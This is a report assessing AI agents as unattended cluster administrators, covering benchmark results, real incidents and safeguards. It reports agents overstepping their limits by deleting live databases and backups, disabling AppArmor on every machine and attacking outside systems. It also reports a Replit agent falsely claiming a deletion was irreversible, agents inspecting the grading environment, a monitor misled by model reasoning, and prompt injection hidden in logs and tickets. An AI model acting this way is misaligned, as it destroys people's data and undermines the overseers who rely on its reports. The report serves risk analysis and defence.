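Of the eight remaining cleanup checks, three cover the job limit on each machine, two cover the maintenance file on each compute node, and three cover copies of configuration files. Debian's package manager leaves these copies behind when an upgrade brings a new default and the administrator keeps the old version. Across 54 attempts, agents passed 188 of 432 checks, or about three and a half of the eight per attempt.

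No attempt on this task was perfect. Eight pairs, from Fable 5 down to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all averaged 0.49, which suggests that they left the same thing undone. It was most likely the packaging files, since leftovers of this kind caused problems for all 18 pairs.

The single cleanup figure counts both failures equally, but they differ in importance. Packaging files don't affect running jobs, and some administrators keep them to compare with their own settings. An old job limit in one machine's file is more dangerous because somebody may later copy that file to the head node.

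### Disks that look healthy

The file server's slow array tests only whether a repair lasts. An artificial delay slows one of its disks, and a startup script restores the delay. If an agent removes the delay but leaves the script, the array recovers but slows down again after a restart, which the checking software detects. Eleven pairs passed every time and four never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the four, while its successor, Sonnet 5, passed all three attempts. Capable agents can find a cause that only acts at startup, at least when a fault leads them to it.

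Ceph is harder because its health report can improve while a problem remains. In the degraded pool, Ceph has to move data between disks to restore the missing copies. Agents repaired the rules that decide where Ceph places data, and the reported status improved, but a separate setting in Ceph's internal configuration database still throttled recovery on one device. Entries of this kind caused 15 of the 18 pairs to fail at least once. Six pairs averaged 0.54 on the task, roughly the score for passing seven of its eight checks and failing the one that agents pass least often.

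A user might not notice the throttle until another disk failed. Recovery would then take longer than it should, and any further failure in that time could destroy the last copy of some files. To find the throttle, the agent has to list every setting that differs from its default and work out which differences somebody intended.

Installing Ceph from scratch on seven virtual machines produced the lowest scores. Only Claude Code with Opus 4.8 succeeded on all three attempts. Several agents ran into the same problem. A profile in AppArmor, the Linux feature that limits what each program can access, stopped Ceph's installer from reading information about the machine. Some agents disabled only that profile, but in one attempt Opus 4.8 turned off AppArmor on all seven machines, which removed its protection from every program on the cluster. That attempt must still have earned full marks, since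 Opus 4.8's average was perfect.

### Evidence that disappears on opening

An agent can fail one task by inspecting the problem. SQLite, a database that stores everything in ordinary files, can write recent changes to a separate log before merging them into the main file. The changes the agent must recover exist only in that log.

Most agents opened the database to inspect it. SQLite then cleaned up automatically, and the changes disappeared. Medcalf explains in the SQLite forum thread *WAL files deleted* (2021) that SQLite should delete the write-ahead log when the last connection closes, unless configured otherwise. According to SQLite's documentation, this cleanup does not happen if the last client was read-only or did not close the database properly. An agent that had opened other databases without losing changes might therefore have no reason to expect a loss.

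The safe approach takes one extra command: the agent copies the main file and the log to another directory, then experiments only on the copy. Five pairs earned full marks on every attempt, while each of the other 13 destroyed the evidence at least once.

The same habit would help on the forty-node cluster. If Slurm's accounting database becomes corrupted, the agent should copy the database files before running a repair tool. If a compute node freezes, the agent should save the error messages on the node's console before restarting it, because a diskless node may keep no other record of the failure.

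### An incident at a university centre

The identity mismatch reproduces a real incident at a university computing centre that used Pelican, software that lets research sites share data. After staff rebuilt a data server, it had a new cryptographic key, but the central registry still had the old one. Other machines no longer trusted the server, and users could not download their files.

To finish the repair, an agent had to make the registry accept the new key, restore the services that cached and routed the data, and mark the incident as closed. Attempts fell short in three ways:

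- Some agents saw the registry list the server as "approved" and stopped. The approval still referred to the old key.
- Other agents corrected the key but made another machine unreachable, so downloads still failed.
- The strongest attempts passed 14 of 15 checks. Downloads worked, but the incident log still had its marker for an open incident.

Agents removed the marker in only one of 54 attempts, which was by Grok 4.5. Eleven pairs averaged 0.50, including Fable 5, which ranked first overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked last. An open marker doesn't harm the data, but a colleague who sees it may investigate a fault that no longer exists or assume that a new alarm belongs to the old incident.

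One agent spent 1,630 steps on this problem and read about 60 million tokens, the word fragments that model providers charge for. It ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose 36 attempts cost an estimated $194, the most of any pair. Fable 5's attempts cost $58, or about $2.07 for each perfect repair, and Grok 4.5's cost $15, or about $0.57. At those prices, the cost of running the model would hardly affect a department's decision, and an unfinished repair that stopped forty nodes would cost far more.

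### The action audit

An agent can reach the correct final state by reckless means, so Gao and colleagues also examined the commands that agents ran. They had logs for 515 of the 648 attempts, and these logs contained 16,511 commands. They flagged 27 of the commands (0.16%), in 16 attempts.

Twenty-two of the flags were for agents that examined the grading environment instead of the fault. These flags came from eight pairs, and 19 were on the database task. Gao and colleagues kept the affected scores, so some results on that task may overstate what the agents could do. None of the flags involved Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5.

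The other five flags are more relevant to a cluster. Opus 4.8 and Cursor's Composer 2.5 were each flagged once for turning off AppArmor everywhere. In two attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash deleted or overwrote files on live copies of a database when it only had to reconcile values that disagreed. Grok 4.5 wiped all the Cassandra data on a machine to make the machine rejoin the group, although the fault was in the network. The published averages imply that four of these five attempts still earned full marks. The data survived because other machines held copies, but a home directory with last night's backup missing would not have that protection.

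For a cluster's owner, the share of repairs that go wrong is a better measure of risk than the 0.16% rate, because agents run dozens of commands per repair. Agents took five serious actions in 515 attempts, or about one per hundred. At that rate, a cluster that needed two such repairs a week would have about one serious action a year. Fable 5 took none in 36 attempts, but even with a true rate as high as 8%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in that many attempts.

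The audit probably undercounts as well. It recorded only the commands it flagged, so the others may never have had a full review. Logs exist for just three of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 36 attempts and one of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's. The audit never flagged opening the SQLite database as destructive, although this was the most common way agents destroyed something they needed.

### How far the results carry over

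InfraBench has only twelve tasks, and seven of them involve distributed systems such as Cassandra and Ceph. None of the twelve covers a slow GPU node or a failed backup. Half an hour is also too short to reveal a log that slowly fills a disk or a certificate that expires months later. InfraBench can force a restart to test whether a repair survives it, but it cannot show how the repair holds up through three months of patches.

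The models tested are also no longer the latest. Gao and colleagues tested no OpenAI models and neither of the models that scored perfectly on SREGym-Lite. InfraBench scores were already rising quickly. In the same harness, the average rose from 52.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 77.2% with Sonnet 5, and most of that gain came from harder repairs such as the disk array and the Ceph installation.

Cleanup hardly improved with stronger models. On the identity mismatch, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.59 and Fable 5 scored 0.50. If removing the marker were technically difficult, stronger models should have done it more often. More likely, the agents did not know anyone expected it. InfraBench's public task packages include neither of the two tasks with cleanup checks, so outsiders cannot see how much the instructions covered finishing the job.

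If the instructions didn't mention an incident log, a human contractor might have left the marker too, but an administrator employed by the centre would have known that an incident stays open until somebody closes it. People make loosely worded requests when they hand over a cluster, so an agent that needs a reminder each time is less useful than that administrator. But a department may supply written guidance in advance, so it would need to write this reminder only once.

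### What a closing checklist could fix

Agents usually follow written rules, at least on short tasks, so a checklist at the end of every repair should prevent many of these failures. *InfraDev* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write infrastructure software. Its written guidance directs agents to checks they often skip, such as whether a change saves the resource it was supposed to save, but contains no answers to particular tasks.

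| Shortfall | Instruction for the agent | Would it be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The repair exists only in memory, or only on disk | Compare the running value with the file | Yes |
| Puppet restores the old setting | Apply the description again and repeat the test | Yes |
| The incident is still open | Close the ticket and clear its marker | Yes |
| Temporary or packaging files remain | List the files that the fault and repair left behind | Usually, if the guidance explains which to keep |
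| A hidden throttle slows recovery | List every setting that differs from its default | Partly; the agent must recognise the wrong one |
| The repair disabled a protection | Compare security settings before and after | Partly; the agent still needs a narrower repair |
| Opening a file destroyed the evidence | Copy the data before examining it | Only at the start, and only if the agent recognises the risk |
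| The agent wiped a machine to make it rejoin | Do not delete data to repair a fault elsewhere | Partly; some faults do require a rebuild |

A cleanup checklist could have raised Fable 5's rate of perfect completion from 77.8% to 94.4% if it had led the agent to complete all six of its attempts on the Slurm task and the identity mismatch. That is the most a checklist could have achieved, because the other two failures were on Ceph. The estimate also assumes the agent would have worked through the list honestly and not ticked off a restart it never tested. The harness could run the simple checks itself, such as comparing the address in a file with the one in use, and reject the final report until they pass.

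To avoid the remaining failures, an agent has to use judgement before it begins the repair. Before wiping a Cassandra machine, it needs to work out whether the data caused the fault and whether every other copy is complete. A checklist can include these questions, but the answers depend on the diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis can make the wipe look reasonable.

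## Damage, attacks and limits on root access

An agent with root access to the storage server can delete every user's files with one command. It might do so because it misread a request, because a path led to the wrong disk, or because somebody hid instructions in text it read. How rare such commands must be depends mostly on how much of the data the owner could recover.

### The price of one deletion

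Suppose the forty-node cluster has 40 users, and the agent completes 500 tasks a year. Each task saves the users two hours of waiting in total. Then a mistaken command deletes the shared storage. The agent does more good than harm only if the chance of this happening in any one task stays below a break-even point:

break-even chance = hours saved per task ÷ hours lost in one deletion

| What the owner can restore | Loss per user | Total loss | Break-even chance per task |
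|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 hours of work | 20,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| Last night's backup, in a day | 8 hours of work, 8 of waiting | 640 hours | 1 in 320 |
| An hourly snapshot, in an hour | Half an hour of work, 1 hour of waiting | 60 hours | 1 in 30 |

Without a backup, a single deletion would cancel the benefit of 10,000 good repairs, or 20 years of the agent's work. The hours are guesses, but they differ so much between rows that better guesses would not change the order.

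InfraBench's audit found about one serious action per hundred attempts. If one in ten of those deleted the shared storage, there would be one deletion per 1,000 tasks. The expected loss per task would be 20 hours without a backup and about 40 minutes with a backup from the previous night. Since the agent would save two hours per task, it would be worth using only on a cluster with a recent backup.

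The unattended-year version of the question is stricter because it allows no permanent data loss. At one deletion per 1,000 tasks, a cluster without backups has a 39% chance of losing its data within the year. With a backup that fails to restore one time in twenty, the chance falls to about 2.5%. That figure assumes the backup fails independently of the deletion, which is wrong if the same command can destroy both the data and the backup.

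Testing alone could not show that an agent is safe enough to work without backups. A tester would need to run about 30,000 tasks in a row without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the agent causes one in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks.

### From request to damage

An early accident, in 2024, disabled a single desktop computer. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had asked an agent he wrote to connect to the desktop from his laptop over SSH. According to Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence*, which reproduces a report from The Register, the agent found the desktop and logged in. Shlegeris expected it to stop there, but it began a software upgrade that included the core of the operating system, edited the settings that control how the machine starts, and restarted the desktop, which then failed to boot.

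Shlegeris's account had administrative rights on the desktop, so the agent did not have to bypass any protection. He was also watching, and let it continue because he found it funny. The model is long out of date, but the same edit, made to the shared image on the forty-node cluster, could stop all 38 compute nodes from starting.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted data from the live database of an application Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin said the agent then told him, wrongly, that the deletion was irreversible. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin's order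 was only text in a conversation and did not remove the agent's access to the database.

A December 2025 disruption at Amazon's cloud business is harder to classify because its cause is disputed. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption. Engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make changes to a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the disruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

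Both accounts can be true. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to carry it out, if the newspaper's sources are right. Amazon has since required a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems. Older kinds of automation also fail. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage that October, which disrupted Snapchat and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

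In the most detailed account from 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing data while using Claude Code to set up a new website with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a record of the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev's was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of his existing systems and began to build duplicates.

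Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder across, and the agent unpacked it, so the state file now described his course platform's live systems. The agent then said it would be cleaner to have Terraform remove everything Terraform had created, which sounded reasonable to Grigorev. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic snapshots.

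Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run the destructive commands and for never fully testing a restore. The agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot he could not see and restored the database after 24 hours.

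Two months later, an AI agent deleted the live database and attached backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in a single API call to the company's host, Railway. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent was working on an unrelated problem and had not been asked to delete anything. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume.

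The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, but the agent used an older route that carried them out immediately. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, put more blame on these systems than on the model. His backups were on the same volume as the live data. Railway recovered everything and now applies the 48-hour delay to every route.

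Grigorev and Crane got their data back because a cloud company could recover it, but a department with forty servers in its own building has no cloud company to do that.

Similar accidents followed later in the year. In August, an agent deleted a developer's home directory during a test of safeguards against deletion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. In November, an AI asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Agents have also attacked outside systems. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) relays a New York Times report of at least four incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to break into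 government and university websites without being told to.

Some reports may blame an agent for a human mistake. In October 2026, sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of a television season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error. Nobody disputes that the backup had failed. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere moved to 2027.

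In the table below, an agent exceeded its scope if it did something nobody asked for, and hit the wrong target if it performed the kind of task requested, but on the wrong thing. A false report is an untrue statement by the agent about its work or the effects of that work.

| Incident | Type of failure | A limit that could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris's desktop | Exceeded scope | An account without administrative rights |
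| Replit | Exceeded scope; false report | No access to the live database |
| Amazon's Kiro | Exceeded scope, if the press account is right | A role with fewer permissions |
| Grigorev's platform | Wrong target; missing backup | Backups that Terraform could not delete |
| PocketOS | Exceeded scope; missing backup | A token for one project; delayed deletion |
| Swedish television series | Missing backup; agent's role disputed | A backup that somebody had tested |

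These cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody reports the thousands of tasks that go smoothly. In several of them, the owner learned only after the deletion how much the agent could access or how little the backups covered.

### When an agent discounts the evidence

A careful administrator checks that they are on the right machine before running a destructive command. An agent can see the evidence of which machine it is on and still misread it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' task was to retrieve hidden text from a fictional company's machine. They were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

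In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of output from that session in isolation to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised its surroundings as real in only 1% of its steps. It could recognise the evidence, but mostly interpreted it to fit what it had already decided.

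Anthropic then replayed the session from a point just before the model committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the connection was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that it might be on a real network in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

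Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. It then downloaded user data and deleted records. On a cluster, an agent could similarly confuse two directories called "archive", or assume that a node called "test3" is a spare when a student is running jobs on it.

Reminders worked, but their effect faded quickly. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. If the model had taken three more steps since the message, it stopped in 40%. A repair on a cluster can take dozens of steps, so the opening instructions may have lost much of their effect by the time an agent reaches a risky command. The harness can repeat the warning immediately before such a command or, better, block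 the command.

In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. The models had been told to attack something and lacked the released products' safeguards, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an administrator's agent would go wrong.

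The assessment also suggests that a four-week demonstration could overstate or understate the risk of running an agent on a real cluster. In the repeat, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. An agent that recognises a test cluster might take risks there that it would avoid on a real one, or it might behave recklessly on a real cluster that it mistakes for a test.

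### Instructions hidden in logs and job names

An attacker can also lead the agent into a mistake. Standing instructions, requests and command output all reach the model as one text, and it has to distinguish orders from information. If a log contains a sentence worded as an order, the model may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists tickets, logs, runbooks and tool output among the places where such text can appear.

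A cluster's users write much of what its administrator reads, which gives them many places to put instructions for an agent. They name their jobs and files, their programs print error messages, and they write the tickets. Normally, writing this text doesn't give them any extra permissions. If a student tries to delete a classmate's directory, Linux checks who owns it and refuses. But root access bypasses that check, so if an agent with root access obeyed text written by the student, the student would in effect have root access too. An outsider with one user's stolen password would be in the same position.

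*LogJack* (2026), a study of agents that debug cloud systems, points out that an attacker needs only some influence over the error messages that applications record, not permissions on the system. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) therefore treats logs as text that an adversary has partly written.

*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, first released in 2025, tested attacks on agents that diagnose and repair online services. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the researchers sent requests that left misleading entries in the services' telemetry, meaning their logs and performance records. The agents read those entries while investigating and took actions that compromised their own clusters. The study, listed as a USENIX Security paper in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), also tested a defence. Because telemetry has a regular structure, ordinary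 software can identify and clean the fields that outsiders control before the model reads them. The defence blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

Attacks can also reach agents through other kinds of text. In an experiment called AIShellJack, which *LogJack* cites, instructions hidden in files that coding agents read succeeded in up to 84% of attempts. *LogJack* also describes a real attack, in which somebody inserted a prompt into an extension for Amazon's Q Developer assistant that told the AI to delete stored data and shut down machines. The agent's own software therefore needs the same protection as the cluster's.

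Cleaning would work for much of what a cluster's agent reads. To explain why a job is waiting, the agent needs the job's number, owner and requested resources, so the harness could leave out the job's name. But the harness cannot remove the free text from a ticket, because that text is the request. It can instead attach the sender's verified identity and limit the changes made in response to those the sender could ask a human administrator to make. A student's ticket could then affect that student's jobs and files, but not the storage server.

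*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tests several simple defences for AI assistants that read security logs. One marks the contents of each field as untrusted data, another filters out suspicious wording, and the strictest limits the model's answer to a few prewritten choices. An agent that only sorts alerts could work within that limit, but one that has to write new repair commands could not. *Poisoning the Watchtower* treats all of these defences as baselines, not complete protection, and *NetInjectBench* cites adaptive attacks that got past several existing defences. A cluster's owner should therefore assume that a hidden instruction will occasionally work, and limit the damage it could do.

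### Safeguards and their cost in autonomy

Administrators used most of the available safeguards long before AI agents existed. The forecast depends on how many of these safeguards an owner can keep while still letting the agent work alone.

| Safeguard | Damage it limits | Cost in autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots and tested backups | Deleted or corrupted data | None, if the agent can restore from them but not delete them |
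| Read-only access by default | Accidents during investigation | Very little |
| Reviewed playbooks | Wrong commands in familiar repairs | New faults must wait for a new playbook |
| Narrow credentials | The reach of any one mistake | Some repairs need several kinds of access |
| Delayed deletion | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Full disks stay full for longer |
| Human approval of irreversible steps | Most of the deletions described above | The agent no longer works unattended |

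Backups offer the most protection for the least interference, as long as the agent can't reach them. A snapshot on the storage server is quick to restore, but an agent with root access there can delete it along with the original. The cluster therefore also needs a copy on a separate machine that accepts new backups but blocks the deletion of old ones. The agent would not have root access to that machine. Under the forecast's rules, people could set this up before the year begins.

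Backups also need to be tested. Since the deletion, Grigorev has had a program build a fresh database from the latest backup every night and run a simple query on it. On a cluster, an ordinary program could restore a random sample of directories each night and compare the files with checksums recorded when the backup was made. This program should run outside the agent's control and report failures to the owner, because the agent might misreport the result.

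Giving the agent read-only access while it investigates, and root only for the repair, is almost as easy. This would have helped Shlegeris, whose request required no changes to the desktop, but not Grigorev, whose agent had permission to delete and was wrong about what it was deleting.

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do by acting on a wrong belief. One account might manage the scheduler, another might create users, and a third might restart nodes through their management controllers. But a repair often needs more than one account. To correct the mistyped address on the storage server, an agent would have to change the server's network settings and possibly the Ansible description too. The agent can't finish some repairs if the owner withholds one of the accounts, but if it can use them all at any time, separating them does little more than make it pause. And unless someone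 removes old keys and tokens from the machines, the agent may find broader access by accident, as an agent did at PocketOS.

Human approval would have caught many of these mistakes, though not all, since Grigorev read the agent's plan and thought it sensible. Approval also takes little time. If one task in ten includes an irreversible step, an owner whose agent handles 500 tasks a year would get about one request a week, which most departments would consider well worthwhile. Yet the unattended-year version doesn't allow people to approve individual commands, so a cluster that sensibly requires approval for irreversible steps could fail the test for a reason unrelated to the agent's ability.

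The agent can close part of the gap by asking people what they want instead of asking them to approve commands. The rules allow it to ask "Does anyone still need the 2023 simulation data?", whereas "May I run this deletion command?" is a request for technical approval. The professor can answer the question about the data without knowing Linux. Her answer keeps the agent from choosing to delete files that somebody still needs, but it doesn't help if the agent then types the wrong path.

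A delay before deletion helps with that mistake. The agent could move the simulation data to a holding area for a week instead of deleting it, which would give users time to notice if the wrong directory had disappeared. Railway's 48 hours would be short for a department, where a user may not look at a directory for months, so the department would still need a backup for mistakes that nobody notices before the delay ends.

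Software can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's automatic mode, which filters out dangerous actions, would have stopped two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. A different monitor, which read the model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. A reviewer should therefore check the command and the state of the machine directly instead of relying on the agent's explanation of them.

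### What cluster operators allow

Several universities have published rules for agents that researchers run on their clusters with ordinary user permissions. These rules do not directly apply to an agent that a cluster's owner appoints as administrator, but they show how much independence operators currently allow agents with far fewer permissions.

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is the strictest of the three. It prohibits any workflow in which an agent repeatedly acts without individual human approval until it reaches a goal. This includes changing code, running it and trying again, or resubmitting a job in response to earlier results. Instructions in a prompt do not satisfy the requirement for human oversight. Coding assistants may suggest and edit code as long as the researcher controls what runs. The administrator's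 agent in the forecast would run the kind of workflow that Arizona forbids its users to run.

Harvard is more permissive. The Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* recommends that beginners use a mode in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs commands that change anything. Researchers may run agents unattended in batch jobs, with limits, in a mode that refuses any action needing approval unless the user's rules already allow it. The institute tells them never to use the mode that skips all permission checks. Cloud-based agents may read only public data unless the researcher's school has an agreement with the provider. This restriction would be awkward for an administrator's agent that can open every file on the cluster.

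Purdue's rules fall between these two. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Gautschi* recommends running the agent on the researcher's own computer and letting it reach the cluster through the centre's tools. The centre's context files tell agents to get confirmation before destructive steps and to keep away from private keys and passwords. The centre holds the user responsible for everything the agent does. That rule would be hard to apply to an agent that ran the cluster alone, because the department would have to decide whether the professor who made a request or whoever set up the agent was responsible for a deletion.

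Administrators set their own limits, and fewer have written them down. In May 2026, Peter Clapham of the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, asked the Beowulf mailing list, a forum for people who build clusters, how others were handling the risks of agents. Dag (2026), in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, finds Claude Code surprisingly useful for operating clusters and finding faults. The agent can freely read logs and run Slurm's reporting commands, and it has limited permission to submit jobs under Dag's account. A human reviews anything that needs root access before it runs.

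For larger changes, the agent writes an Ansible playbook or a script. Automatic checkers look for errors and security problems, and for complex work a "review committee" of five agents also reads the files. Dag then always reads the result and runs it by hand. The agent must also check its commands against a collection of technical documents, and Dag estimates that this check finds a mistake 90% of the time in settings for Slurm and other specialised software. That is one person's impression, but it explains why Dag, though an enthusiast, still does not let the agent run these changes itself. Grigorev also now has the agent prepare a plan and types the commands himself.

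## Keeping the cluster running for months

Over a year, a small cluster will have many minor faults and some broken parts, and it will need a lot of maintenance that nobody requests. An agent that does well on single tasks can still fall behind, because the work it leaves unfinished accumulates.

### How many faults to expect

The most useful public fault counts come from Meta. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records from two clusters that use Slurm. The larger one, with 16,000 GPUs, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days, and the smaller one, with 8,000, had 2.34. A node-day is one node running jobs for one day. At the higher rate, 50 nodes in constant use would have a fault about every three days:

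50 nodes × 365 days × 6.5 ÷ 1,000 = 119 faults a year

The lower rate gives 43 faults. The last column below shows the worst case at the higher rate, in which every unresolved fault disables a different node until the end of the year.

| Faults the agent finishes | Left over from 119 | Left over from 43 | Average share of nodes out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 26 | 9 | 26% |
| 95% | 6 | 2 | 6% |
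| 99% | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1% |

The best agent on InfraBench completed 78% of its attempts perfectly, but most of its shortfalls were in cleanup and would not stop a node. Expecting to lose a quarter of the cluster is therefore too pessimistic. Completing every repair would still be very hard. An agent that completes 99% of repairs has a 30% chance of getting through all 119 faults, and it would need to complete 99.9% to have a 90% chance. The unattended-year version doesn't require a perfect record, and a department can manage with one dead compute node, though not with a dead storage server.

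The forty-node cluster would probably have fewer faults than this. Each of Meta's nodes has eight GPUs, and the rates cover only jobs on more than 128 GPUs that failed because of infrastructure problems. Nodes without GPUs lack many of the parts that broke. At the higher rate, the six GPU nodes alone would have about 14 faults a year. But older machines have more worn parts and often no warranty, and the rates leave out most of what goes wrong on a head node or in users' own software.

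The failure rate also varied over time. On Meta's larger cluster, the 30-day average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days, which on 50 nodes would mean 4 to 26 faults in a month. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a few nodes caused a spike the next summer. An agent that missed such a shared cause might fail a dozen times in a row, when one repair could have prevented all of those faults.

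### Commands, power switches and hands

A fault's symptom often doesn't show whether the agent can fix it alone. When the operating system can no longer find a GPU, the cause may be a driver error, a poor electrical contact or a broken chip. The agent should try the remedies in the order below, because each is slower than the one before.

| Remedy | Faults it can clear |
|---|---|
| Commands on the node | A stopped service; a lost connection to shared storage; a faulty driver version |
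| A power cycle through the management controller | A frozen operating system; a GPU that stays missing after a driver reload |
| A person in the machine room | A failed GPU, memory module or power supply; a loose cable; a blocked fan |

Even the second remedy can be slow. On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, staff reset a whole node instead of a single GPU, according to *Story of Two GPUs* (2025). Letting running jobs finish, doing the maintenance and restarting the node can take up to 48 hours, and a faster administrator would save little of that time.

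Ordinary software can handle the first response to a fault. Meta's clusters run health checks every five minutes, remove a failing node from the queue and resubmit its jobs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on training a language model, describes a system called Beaker that runs a short calculation on the GPUs before each job and sets the node aside if the calculation fails. With such checks, if a fault occurs at three in the morning, the department loses one node until the agent deals with it, rather than a night of jobs.

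No public figures divide faults neatly among the three remedies. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If those are percentages of nodes, a 50-node cluster would have 12 to 30 hardware failures a year. Among nodes that failed repeatedly at Meta, the cause was a GPU in 28% of cases and a memory module in 21%. Renting machines removes much of the repair work, whereas a department with its own server room has to send someone to do it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) traces most of one group of node failures to power faults, which the cluster's provider promptly fixed.

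Suppose node 23 reports memory errors that return after a restart. The agent and a technician could divide the repair like this:

1. **Identify the part.** The management controller's log names the memory slot. The agent checks the module's serial number against the inventory.
2. **Drain the node.** When its running jobs finish, the agent shuts the node down and turns on its locator light, so that the technician doesn't open node 24.
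3. **Open the warranty case.** The agent sends the vendor the serial numbers, the error log and a delivery address.
4. **Replace the module.** The technician reads out the slot's label before removing anything, then swaps the module and restores power.
5. **Test the replacement.** The agent confirms the new serial number and the amount of memory, runs a memory test for several hours and compares the node's speed with its acceptance results. Then it returns the node to the queue and arranges for the technician to post the old module back.

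Blaming the wrong component for a fault can waste two weeks, because the vendor replaces a part that wasn't broken and the fault comes back. Kokolis and colleagues warn that this mistake is common.

### Duties without an alarm

No request or alert prompts the duties below, so each of them needs a timer.

| Duty | What happens if nobody does it | When the agent should act |
|---|---|---|
| Security patches | Attackers can use known flaws | Weekly, and when a vendor issues a warning |
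| Backup tests | The owner discovers a useless backup after losing the data | Monthly, in addition to automatic nightly checks |
| Certificates | Users suddenly cannot reach a service | A month before each expiry date |
| Disk space | Jobs crash because they cannot write their output | Weekly, from the rate of growth |
| Capacity planning | Queues lengthen, and new nodes arrive a year late | Before each budget round |

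A simple alarm often goes off too late. Suppose the shared storage holds 200 terabytes, users have filled 160, and they add two a week. It will be full in 20 weeks. If approval and delivery of new disks take 12 weeks, the agent must request them within the next eight weeks. An alarm set at 95% full would go off with only five weeks left.

Patching is the most demanding of these duties. Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI to find flaws in widely used software, and they publish the details. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) warn in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* that attackers can easily use openly available models to turn those details into working attacks. They found no clear jump by August in the flaws recorded for Nvidia's GPU driver, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker. Recorded flaws did increase across Nvidia's and AMD's AI software as a whole, but they thought heavier use and faster change were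 a more likely cause than AI finding bugs.

A security flaw matters only if the cluster runs the affected software, so the agent needs an exact list of what is installed. It can compare that list with new warnings each week, start patching with the machines that outsiders can reach, and restart compute nodes as their jobs end. If jobs can run for seven days, the last node may not get a new operating system kernel until a week after the first.

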